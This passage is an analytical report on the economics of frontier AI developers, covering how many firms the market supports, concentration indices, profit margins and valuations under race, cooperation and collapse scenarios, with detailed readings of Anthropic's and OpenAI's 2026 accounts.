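# The market structure of frontier AI under a race, cooperation and collapse

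## Three scenarios and three measures

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, with Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still in contention. The number of frontier developers the market can support, their profit margins and their valuations are separate measures. All three depend on whether the companies race without regulation, work under shared limits on development, or face a breakdown in which money, customers or legal permission runs out.

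### What a developer sells and what it costs

Developers sell access to their models. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, and individuals can subscribe monthly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed unusually full details of this business in October 2026, when it filed its accounts ahead of selling shares to the public. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. But five customers brought in roughly a quarter of its revenue, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

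Economists can treat an AI developer much like any other firm. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares it to a pizzeria. A pizzeria turns ingredients, rent and labour into pizza, and a developer turns data and computing power ("compute") into tokens. Developers differ from other firms in their cost structure. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe a large cost for pre-training a model, a smaller one for adapting it to each area of use, and a low cost for answering each request. Training and adaptation are fixed costs because they do not depend on how much the company sells, and they are sunk if the company cannot recover them when it leaves the market. The marginal cost is that of the compute needed to answer one more request. A developer can spread the same training cost over more users and over many uses, such as coding, law and travel planning,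 which favours big companies over small ones.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that compute spending, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. The second figure is an estimate because Anthropic does not disclose the exact division.

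Ordinary software has the same lopsided cost structure, but its marginal cost is close to zero. AI's is higher because chips can process only so many tokens an hour. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models marginal cost as c + k/(1 − u), where c is a baseline such as electricity, k sets how much congestion raises the cost and u is the share of capacity in use. The congestion term is 2k at half capacity, 10k at 90% and 100k at 99%. A developer with nearly full data centres therefore has little reason to slash prices to win customers it could not serve. Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, but this protection against price cuts would vanish if supply overtook demand.

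Whether compute for serving customers counts as marginal depends on the time horizon. Over several years a developer can buy more or less of it, but over a few months it mostly can't, because it has already signed the contracts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion by the end of September 2026. The company can get out of some of these, including a SpaceX deal that it can drop from 2027 on 90 days' notice. Muppidi and Hirsch note that under the contracts it cannot cancel, it pays whether or not it uses the computing power. This matters a lot in a bust, when a developer stuck with paid-for, idle chips would rationally accept almost any price above the cost of running them.

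Fixed costs also recur. Gertz and Kilcrease observe that within a few months of a leading model's release, there is usually a better closed model and a free open-weight model of comparable performance. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that others can run and adapt it.) The relevant fixed cost is therefore mainly the yearly cost of staying at the frontier, rather than the cost of one model, and it is rising. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, projects that the cost of one frontier-class training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of reproducing the previous generation's abilities drops toward $5 million.

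There is only thin evidence that customers pay for this through higher prices. Across 18 models, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) associates a 1% higher training cost with a 0.43% higher price. The estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and models that cost more to train tend to be better, so they would sell for more anyway.

### Suppliers below, applications above

Developers are in the middle of a supply chain. Below them are the chip designers and manufacturers, and the cloud companies that rent out data centres. Above them are application makers, who use someone else's model to build products for lawyers, programmers or shoppers. Developers also sell applications, such as ChatGPT, so they compete with some of their own customers.

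So far, profit has been concentrated at the bottom of the supply chain. Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, kept 75% of its revenue after production costs in its 2025 financial year, according to Gertz and Kilcrease. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites journalists' reports that OpenAI's 2025 financial statement showed costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its compute, resell its models and compete with it.

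Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* concludes that competition among developers will stay intense and that the gains will go instead to hardware companies and the firms that use the models. Anthropic's recent accounts don't fit this view well, at least for now, because the company keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. But the view concerns long-run profits, and a few quarters of scarce compute can't show who will earn them.

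### Number, margin, valuation

One measure is the number of developers, but that number depends on which firms one includes. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, yet it still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it. In a simple count, a company with half the sales has the same weight as one with a hundredth. Economists therefore add a concentration index, the HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. It ranges from near 0 for many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

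Margin has several meanings, and people mix them up constantly.

- The price-cost margin is the share of the price that exceeds marginal cost. Most economic models produce this one, and companies almost never publish it.
- The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.
- The operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and training.

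The same company can look highly profitable or unprofitable depending on the measure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a gross margin of 85% but an operating loss of $693 million, or an operating margin of about −4%. For 2025 as a whole, its operating margin was around −175%, based on the revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

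Valuation is the price that investors put on a whole company. It reflects the profit they expect in future years, with distant and doubtful profit counting for less. The figure also depends on which shares are counted. At its offer price of $83 a share in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding and about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted count, which adds shares promised but not yet issued. Both figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $2 trillion in the headlines matches the diluted count at the opening price of $111.50. Hours later the shares traded around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That was a fall of 11%, though neither the company's costs nor its list of rivals had changed that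 day.

A market with few firms doesn't necessarily have high margins, and high margins don't necessarily lead to high valuations. Korinek and Vipra describe a market in November 2024 in which the top four developers' models were so similar that the best would beat the fourth-best in only 57.7% of head-to-head user votes. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Four firms can compete as hard as forty when customers see little difference between them and choose on price. Investors had still valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024.

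Valuations can also be high when there are many developers. Suppose twenty developers each just break even. Investors are sure that one of them will gain commercial leadership, and that the extra value this brings is worth $4 trillion today, but they can't tell which one it will be. Each company has a one-in-twenty chance, so each is worth $200 billion despite making no profit. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is real, which makes a high valuation weak evidence about how many developers will survive.

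### Race, cooperation, collapse

What separates the scenarios is who sets the speed and the spending, who may enter, and whether revenue or finance holds up.

In a race, each developer chooses its own speed and budget, with no binding common limit beyond ordinary law. Anyone who can raise the money may enter, and entry can be quick. xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. Companies may keep racing even when they would prefer not to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace of new releases across the industry, but Business Standard noted that Anthropic kept releasing models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the share prospectus, concludes that the company will take in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if everyone does.

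Cooperation starts where that condition is met. Developers or governments set shared limits on speed, spending, entry or safety, and in the strict form a common rule binds every developer equally. The White House accord of September 2026 is one test case. A cap on training budgets makes the frontier cheaper to reach and so leaves room for more firms, while a licence that few can get leaves room for fewer. Competition authorities may see limits that companies agree among themselves as collusion.

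Collapse means that revenue, finance or permission to operate fails and firms leave the market in numbers. It covers at least three quite different events:

- **A financial bust.** Customers keep buying, but not enough to cover what developers and their suppliers have promised to pay. Because chip makers, cloud companies and developers invest in one another and buy from one another, trouble at one can spread fast.
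- **A loss of pricing power.** Usage may keep growing while cheap or free models drag prices down. Matsuoka distinguishes "sticky" prices for top models, which contracts and switching costs hold up, from "coupled" prices, which fall along with the mass market. In the spring of 2026 they still looked sticky, with top models charging more than a hundred times the price of some cheap ones.
- **A shutdown after a disaster or by law.** The business may be healthy the day before. Matsuoka cites a mild precedent from June 2026, when a US government directive suspended a new frontier model days after its launch.

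The scenarios can also follow one another. A race may end in a disaster that leads to a shutdown, and governments may later permit a restart under a common rule. Or a race may lead to overbuilding and a bust, after which the two or three surviving companies find it easier to agree on limits than ten did. Cooperation can also break down into a race again. An investor who buys shares today may live through all three scenarios, so it is a mistake to assign each one a probability as if only one could happen.

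### Which models give which measure

No single kind of economic model produces all the measures. The families divide the work roughly as follows.

| Family of models | What it gives | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Entry models | Number of developers, price-cost margins | Industry revenue, fixed cost, how firms compete |
| Race models | Speed of development, risk of disaster | Number of racers, size of the prize |
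| Asset-pricing models | Valuations | Expected profits, hazard, discount rate |

The hazard is the probability per unit of time of a disaster that ends every developer's profits. The table also works as a procedure when read from top to bottom, because each family supplies something that the next one needs. Errors in one family therefore carry over to the families below it.

A brief search found no published study that covers number, margin and valuation in all three scenarios. Matsuoka comes nearest, with five scenarios for 2026–2030 and a probability for each, including 25% for a "commoditisation crash". None of the five is a cooperation scenario, and they depend on token demand, memory prices and the stickiness of top prices. The probabilities are judgments rather than estimates, and the crash's probability began at 15%, rose to 30% and returned to 25% over five rounds of revision. *The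 AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) sets out three competitive scenarios that depend on whether spending on data centres pays off.

Other scenario studies address different questions, so readers have to piece together the full comparison from several sources. Gertz and Kilcrease compare a monopoly, a handful of firms and a commodity market, mainly for their effects on national security. RAND models competing blocs by their technology, deployment and capital, and doesn't track individual companies. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five futures from two variables, one of which is whether automated research speeds up progress.

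### An invented market

A single made-up market makes the parts easier to compare. Its customers spend $400 billion a year in total (S), and each firm spends $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier (F). Total spending does not change with price, so if the price halves, customers buy twice as much. Firms compete on quantity, meaning each decides how much to supply and the price settles where customers buy all of it. This assumption suits an industry short of chips better than one with spare chips.

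All of these numbers are invented. They are not forecasts, and they are not comparable with Anthropic's reported revenue. Even without a model, it is clear that $400 billion in revenue can cover a $20 billion fixed cost for at most twenty firms, and only if serving customers costs nothing. Since serving customers does cost money, the real limit is a good deal lower.

The scenarios then become changes to S and F. In a race, F rises because it is an endogenous sunk cost, which firms choose to raise to outdo each other on quality. A common rule can hold F down or fix the number of firms directly. A financial bust or a shutdown reduces S. A loss of pricing power is harder to represent. Customers in this market spend the same $400 billion however far the price falls, so the change has to come through how firms compete.

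## Counting the frontier developers

The number of developers is an output of an entry model and an input to a race model, so comparing the scenarios requires a count of today's market. Published counts for 2026 range from three to 47 developers. Most of the difference comes from what qualifies a company as a developer and whether the count gives bigger companies more weight.

### Developers, models and the best-value line

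The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives the widest count, 47 developers. It also counts active text models, which grew much faster than the number of developers, from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026. The average number of models per developer rose from two or three to nearly ten.

Some of this growth comes from how the database counts models. Its method note, the OECD's *AIKoD data*, defines a model as a unique combination of six characteristics: the base model, its variant, its version, the date of its last update, its number of parameters and the amount of text it can take in at once. If a developer reissues a model that can take in longer documents, the count goes up by one. The database also covers only publicly available models, and access restrictions may leave China underrepresented.

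A third OECD count is narrower. It covers developers with a model on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, the line of best performance for a given price. To draw the line, researchers first give each text model a quality score, which is a weighted average of results on tests of varying difficulty. Then they work out a single price. Developers charge different rates for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes, so the OECD takes 75% of the first rate plus 25% of the second. A model that costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written has a blended price of $4. Reasoning models also bill for working that the customer never sees, and the OECD multiplies their writing rate by a coefficient to allow for it. (The note defines the coefficient as final output divided by total output, which would make reasoning models look cheaper. The wording is probably upside down.)

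The line then joins the models that offer the lowest price for their quality in a given month. Take four invented models:

- A scores 90 and costs $10.
- B scores 80 and costs $2.
- C scores 78 and costs $3.
- D scores 60 and costs $0.20.

A, B and D are on the line, even though D is far weaker than A. C is off it because B is better and cheaper, although C may well have many customers.

The number of developers on the line rose from 2 to 8 over about three years, a longer period than the other two counts cover. As D's case shows, these eight are not necessarily the eight most capable developers, and the group changes often. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found five or six developers alternating on the line and about ten more close behind. Cheaper and better models replaced 30% of those on the line each month, which implies an average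 stay of a little over three months. A count over a whole year would therefore be higher than a count in any one month.

### Weighting developers by size

Unlike the HHI, these counts ignore firm size. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares. If five firms hold 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a market, it is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, here about 3.5. US competition agencies now treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They used 2,500 until 2023, and some papers still do.

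The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. If an analyst widens this market to include a neighbouring one of equal size, in which ten other firms hold 10% each, every firm's share halves. The original five firms then contribute about 712 points and the ten added firms contribute 250. The index falls from 2,850 to about 960, even though no firm has gained or lost a customer.

Published indices for AI differ for similar reasons. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates or reports three, based on models released, usage and developers' home countries. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses recorded business relationships, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* uses estimated market shares. The spending shares come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a yearly report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The report doesn't give an index, so the figure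 in the table comes from squaring its shares.

| Share of what | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships | to June 2026 | about 360 | 27.6 firms | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
| Frontier models released | 2025 | about 490 | 20 firms | Akimitsu |
| Usage on OpenRouter | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 firms | Akimitsu |
| Estimated market | early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 firms | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
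| Estimated market | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 firms | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Companies' spending on model access | September 2026 | about 4,070 | 2.5 firms | Menlo Ventures |
| Frontier models released, by country | 2026, to July | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries | Akimitsu |

An index of models released gives every model the same weight, regardless of revenue. Akimitsu's figure of 490 rests on data from Epoch AI, a research group, which uses a generous definition of the frontier and has 164 frontier models in its sample for 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of these, or 48%, and American ones 68. Chinese models receive 89% of what US companies spend on open-weight models, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report. But open-weight models receive only 4% of what those companies spend on models overall. Chinese open-weight models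 therefore have under 4% of the American corporate market, although Chinese organisations made almost half of the releases.

The index of business relationships is even further from a measure of revenue. It covers a network of 1,204 actors traced from an initial list of 36 model providers, so its result, equivalent to 27.6 equal-sized firms, partly reflects that list.

**Usage.** OpenRouter is a platform that gives software makers access to hundreds of models. On the day Akimitsu measured its usage, the largest developer had 19% and no other reached 16%. The platform attracts customers who want to switch between models, and its data leave out purchases made directly from developers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI through Ramp, a payments company, use a routing platform such as OpenRouter. Usage also counts cheap and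 expensive tokens equally, and automated agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens.

The pooled figure also hides differences between kinds of work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) calculated separate indices from OpenRouter's 2025 traffic and found that a few commercial providers dominated programming, translation, legal and health-related tasks, so a law firm choosing a model faces a more concentrated market than 1,149 suggests.

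**Estimated market shares.** The concentration index in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* is the only one here that covers three years with one method, and it falls by more than half, to 2,086. Over that period, OpenAI's estimated share drops from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rises from zero to 13%. The shares are consistent with the final index, since OpenAI's 34% alone accounts for 1,156 points. The fall is plausible because OpenAI had few rivals in early 2023, but the exact levels deserve little weight because the paper has no sales data. It uses price lists for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of models and their training, and 62 past prices, and it acknowledges that its shares are proxies. It also calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which is true only under the old threshold of 2,500.

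**Countries.** Two countries with equal shares would score 5,000, so an index of 5,539 mostly reflects the fact that nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. Akimitsu calls the figure provisional because it covers only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce it, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The 2025 counts cover seven times as many models and give an index of a little over 4,000.

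### What customers pay

For profit margins and valuations, spending matters more than releases or tokens. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic received 55% of companies' spending on API access in September 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. (An API lets a customer's own software call the model.) The squares of these shares add up to an index of 4,067, and the remaining 5% could add at most 25. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, for an index of 2,770. By this measure the market became more concentrated over the year, going from the equivalent of 3.6 equal firms to 2.5.

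The same report also puts the three companies' combined share at 69%, up from 50%. This share is of a larger total, the $177 billion a year that companies spend on deploying AI, of which $77 billion goes to applications. A 95% share in one report and a 69% share in another may therefore describe the same three firms in the same month.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranked first. Another venture capital firm, a16z, is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Timing can't explain much of the gap between the two firms' estimates, because Menlo put OpenAI's share at only 27% in 2025.

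The samples may explain more of the disagreement. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers, while a16z surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, in Ramp's payment data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Including or missing a few of these buyers can easily change which company leads a survey. Even so, the surveys all show a highly concentrated market. The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to have a 53% share in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which gives an index of about 3,460.

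Company revenue supports Menlo's ranking, although OpenAI and Anthropic calculate it differently. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI records only its own portion of some of those sales, as the Russian-language *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for model access and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80. Using OpenAI's method would have to reduce Anthropic's figure by 41% to close the gap, which seems too much for this one difference. OpenAI's total also includes ChatGPT advertising, so the two figures don't cover the same market. Calculating market shares would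 require comparable revenue from Google and the other developers.

### Who is at the frontier

Menlo's three frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Gertz and Kilcrease put the same three in the lead. Google is included for its models rather than its share of API spending, which has fallen to 9%.

The list usually includes two more American developers, SpaceXAI and Meta. SpaceXAI makes the Grok models and appears on older lists as xAI. In October 2026, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid it, up from 4.1% a month earlier, and Kharazian expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's Llama is the most popular American open-weight model among US companies but has 7% of their open-weight spending.

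The Chinese developers usually counted are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Spending data suggest adding Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Moonshot's Kimi has 61% of American companies' spending on open-weight models, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Qwen 3%. With Llama's 7%, these shares give an index of about 4,130, so open-weight spending is as concentrated as the whole market for model access. American spending is a poor guide to Chinese developers, though, because it leaves out their sales in China.

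This makes nine developers, five American and four Chinese. Only the first three are uncontroversial.

### How far open-weight models lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a leading closed model's score on a test and count the months until an open-weight model matches it. Gertz and Kilcrease put the lag at a few months. The result depends on the test, since an open-weight model can match closed models on exam questions well before it matches them on long programming jobs. It also depends on the starting date. This is normally the public release, but the OECD notes that Anthropic released its Mythos models only to a select group of companies. The lag would be longer if counted from when a developer first had a model working internally.

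Open-weight models are much further behind in their share of spending. They handle 19% of the tokens that US companies use but receive only 4% of the money. Price accounts for all of this difference. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, so 19% of the tokens would bring in about 4% of spending. Price doesn't explain why companies still send 81% of their tokens to models that cost five times as much. Convenience, security reviews and existing contracts could play a part, but the simplest explanation is that companies think a few months' lead is worth paying for. Their choice could change quickly if the lead shrinks or if they decide that models from a few months ago are good enough.

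### Choosing a count

The right starting count depends on the question.

| Question | Start from | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who can set prices for top models? | 3 developers, or 2.5 equal-sized ones | They receive about 95% of API spending |
| How many firms can cover the cost of the frontier? | 3, with 9 as an upper limit | Not all nine pay the full cost of keeping up |
| How many are racing? | 9 | A developer that trails today could still win |
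| Who must accept a common rule? | 9 developers and 2 governments | One strong developer outside the rule can undo it |
| What could customers switch to if the leaders failed? | 8, with 47 as an upper limit | Many tasks don't need the best model |

The entries for the race and the common rule are the least certain, because both depend on who could reach the frontier within a year or two, and sales data can't show that.

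Bad counts often square percentages that are not market shares. Ramp's October figures are easy to misuse this way: 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. These add up to 91.7%, more than the 56.8% of businesses that paid for any AI, because many pay more than one developer. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that the index records only whether a business made a payment in a given month. A business that spends $20 counts the same as one that spends $20 million.

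Joining two series that measure different things is just as bad. Comparing the estimated 4,558 for early 2023 with the OpenRouter figure of 1,149 for July 2026 would imply a 75% fall in concentration, which neither source supports.

Some counts also include companies because they sell access to models that others made. For example, Microsoft's cloud offers models from the French developer Mistral, and the OECD lists Microsoft as the provider and Mistral as the developer. Counting providers as developers would add dozens of cloud companies that have never trained a model.

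Ownership is harder to account for, because an ordinary HHI treats Google and Anthropic as independent even though Google owns a stake in Anthropic. Counting them as one company would raise the index based on Menlo's market shares from 4,070 to about 5,060. A minority stake gives Google much less control than a merger would, so the lower figure is the better starting point, but it probably understates the concentration.

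## Reading profit margins

Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show a profit of $2.5 billion, a loss of $567 million or a loss of $23.3 billion, depending on which costs are counted.

### From revenue to net loss

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results from the updated share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November. The investor research site Sacra gives the size of the compute bill and the accounting charge in its company profile, *Anthropic*. The table combines the two sources, and its two "other" lines were calculated by subtraction.

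| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure, for all purposes | −9.86 |
| Other running costs | −7.66 |
| Operating loss | −0.57 |
| Change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −21.94 |
| Other items | −0.79 |
| Net loss | −23.29 |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%, from the second quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. The company estimates that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million, roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have been.

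**Serving and research** are easier to separate in the accounts for the first half of the year. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers, 19 cents on partner fees and marketing, 60 cents on research and development and 10 cents on everything else, or $1.04 in all. The 60 cents is based on a figure of $9.7 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes that figure as computing costs for research, which can't be right because Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year was $8.95 billion. It is probably the full research and development budget, including salaries.

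Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter followed a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Short-term compute costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, and it made up half of the quarter's compute bill. If Anthropic had paid 12% less for it, there would have been no operating loss. The donation charge involves no cash, and without it Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

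Companies often publish an adjusted figure that leaves such charges out. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. The adjustment also leaves out about $1.1 billion that is mostly share-based pay. This is harder to justify, because employees would presumably want cash if they didn't get shares, and the cost comes back every quarter.

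**The net loss** comes mostly from Anthropic's rising valuation. Some investors lent it money through convertible notes, which are loans they can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $150 billion, the note is worth $1.5 billion, and the company must record a $500 million loss even though no money has left it. A fall in its value would produce a gain.

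Hindustan Times reported that this charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it made up $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss, so the net loss is a poor measure of the company's profit margins. Over the same period, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

### OpenAI's accounts, and what counts as serving a customer

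OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, based on documents for investors, that its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion while its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. A loss of $10.9 billion is 109% of $10 billion, so the reported loss appears to be the adjusted one. The fair comparison is therefore with Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion rather than its loss of $567 million, which makes the gap between the companies about $13 billion for the quarter. The companies may adjust their results differently, but stock pay could hardly account for a gap that large.

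About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for the service, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026 to earn revenue from the rest. By August, advertising was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*. That is less than a tenth of OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter.

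Free users also make published gross margins hard to compare. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had a gross margin of 33% in 2025, when it spent more than $8 billion on answering requests. Only about $4.5 billion of that went to serving paying users. Leaving out the cost of free users doubles the margin. Anthropic's margin changes less under the same calculation, based on cost estimates from Tom's Hardware.

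| Gross margin | Counting paying users only | Counting free users too |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 66% | 33% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 12% | about 2% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | about 81% |

The better column depends on the purpose of free access. If free access is meant to win paying customers, its cost belongs with marketing. If the company earns advertising revenue from free users, serving them is a cost of earning that revenue.

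The two companies record sales through cloud partners differently, which affects their margins as well as their revenue. If a $100 sale costs $15 to serve and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the partner's cut as a marketing cost, so its gross margin is 85%. A developer that recorded only its own $80 would have a gross margin of 81% on the same sale.

### Profit per model, loss per year

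Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that yearly accounts hide a profitable business. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, relates his example. A developer trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and it brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the developer also spends $1 billion training the next one. The first model has doubled the money put into it, yet the company loses $800 million that year. (The example ignores the cost of serving customers. With a gross margin of 50%, the first model would only break even.)

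A hypothetical case with slower growth, separate from the $400 billion market, shows how long this can go on. Each model costs three times as much to train as the one before and, in the year after its training, earns 1.5 times its training cost after serving costs.

| Year | Earned by last year's model ($ billion) | Spent training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
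| 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | −9 |
| 4 | 27 | 54 | −27 |
| 5 | 81 | 54 | +27 |

No model loses money, but the company's losses grow until year 5, when it stops raising its training budget. The company's yearly profit is T × (r − g), where T is the previous year's training spending, r is what a model earns per dollar of training, and g is the current year's training spending divided by T. The company loses money whenever g is greater than r. In year 4, its profit is 18 × (1.5 − 3) = −27.

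*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* reaches the same conclusion by looking at how developers use compute. A developer with a gross margin of 50% can use half its compute to serve customers, and their payments cover the other half too, which it uses for research. Developers lose money because they want three times as much compute the next year, and the losses would end if they stopped growing.

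But a developer can't safely stop on its own. Dubach points out that open-weight models would catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. r would then fall just as the company was trying to collect its profits. If every developer stopped at once, r might hold up, which is one reason a common rule could be worth more to developers than the money they would save on training.

As budgets grow, each new model also puts more money at risk. In the invented example, the first three models make a combined profit of $13 billion. If the fourth brought in half the revenue the company expected, it would lose $13.5 billion, more than the first three made together.

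Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic has nevertheless reached an adjusted profit because its revenue has grown faster. OpenAI still fits the pattern of the table, except that nobody outside the company can be sure that its models earn back their costs.

### How long a model earns

The second model in the invented case costs $6 billion to train and earns $0.75 billion a month after serving costs, so it repays its training cost in eight months. Over a year it earns $9 billion. If a rival's release made it obsolete after four months, it would have earned only $3 billion, half its training cost, even if its price, customers and serving costs had not changed before then.

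Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they estimated revenue and costs for everything it sold in those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and computing the answers cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Staff, marketing and office costs used up that profit. OpenAI also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Repaying that from a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month would have taken ten months.

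The $5 billion is the weakest number. OpenAI's earlier work on reasoning models also went into GPT-5, which would make the cost higher. Some of the money will also have produced knowledge that OpenAI reused in later models, which would make the cost lower. Sevilla and colleagues admit there is no clean way to divide the research between models, and per-model accounts will always have this problem. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, with two other versions in between. If those releases share most of their research, it hardly makes sense to ask whether each one paid for itself.

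How long a model keeps its value depends largely on rivals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* assumes that customers care about how capable a model is relative to the others on offer, so one developer's progress reduces the value of everyone else's models, including the leader's. The paper calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Unlike an ordinary factory, which loses value as it wears out, a model can lose most of its value in a week without changing at all.

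### Why price might fall to cost

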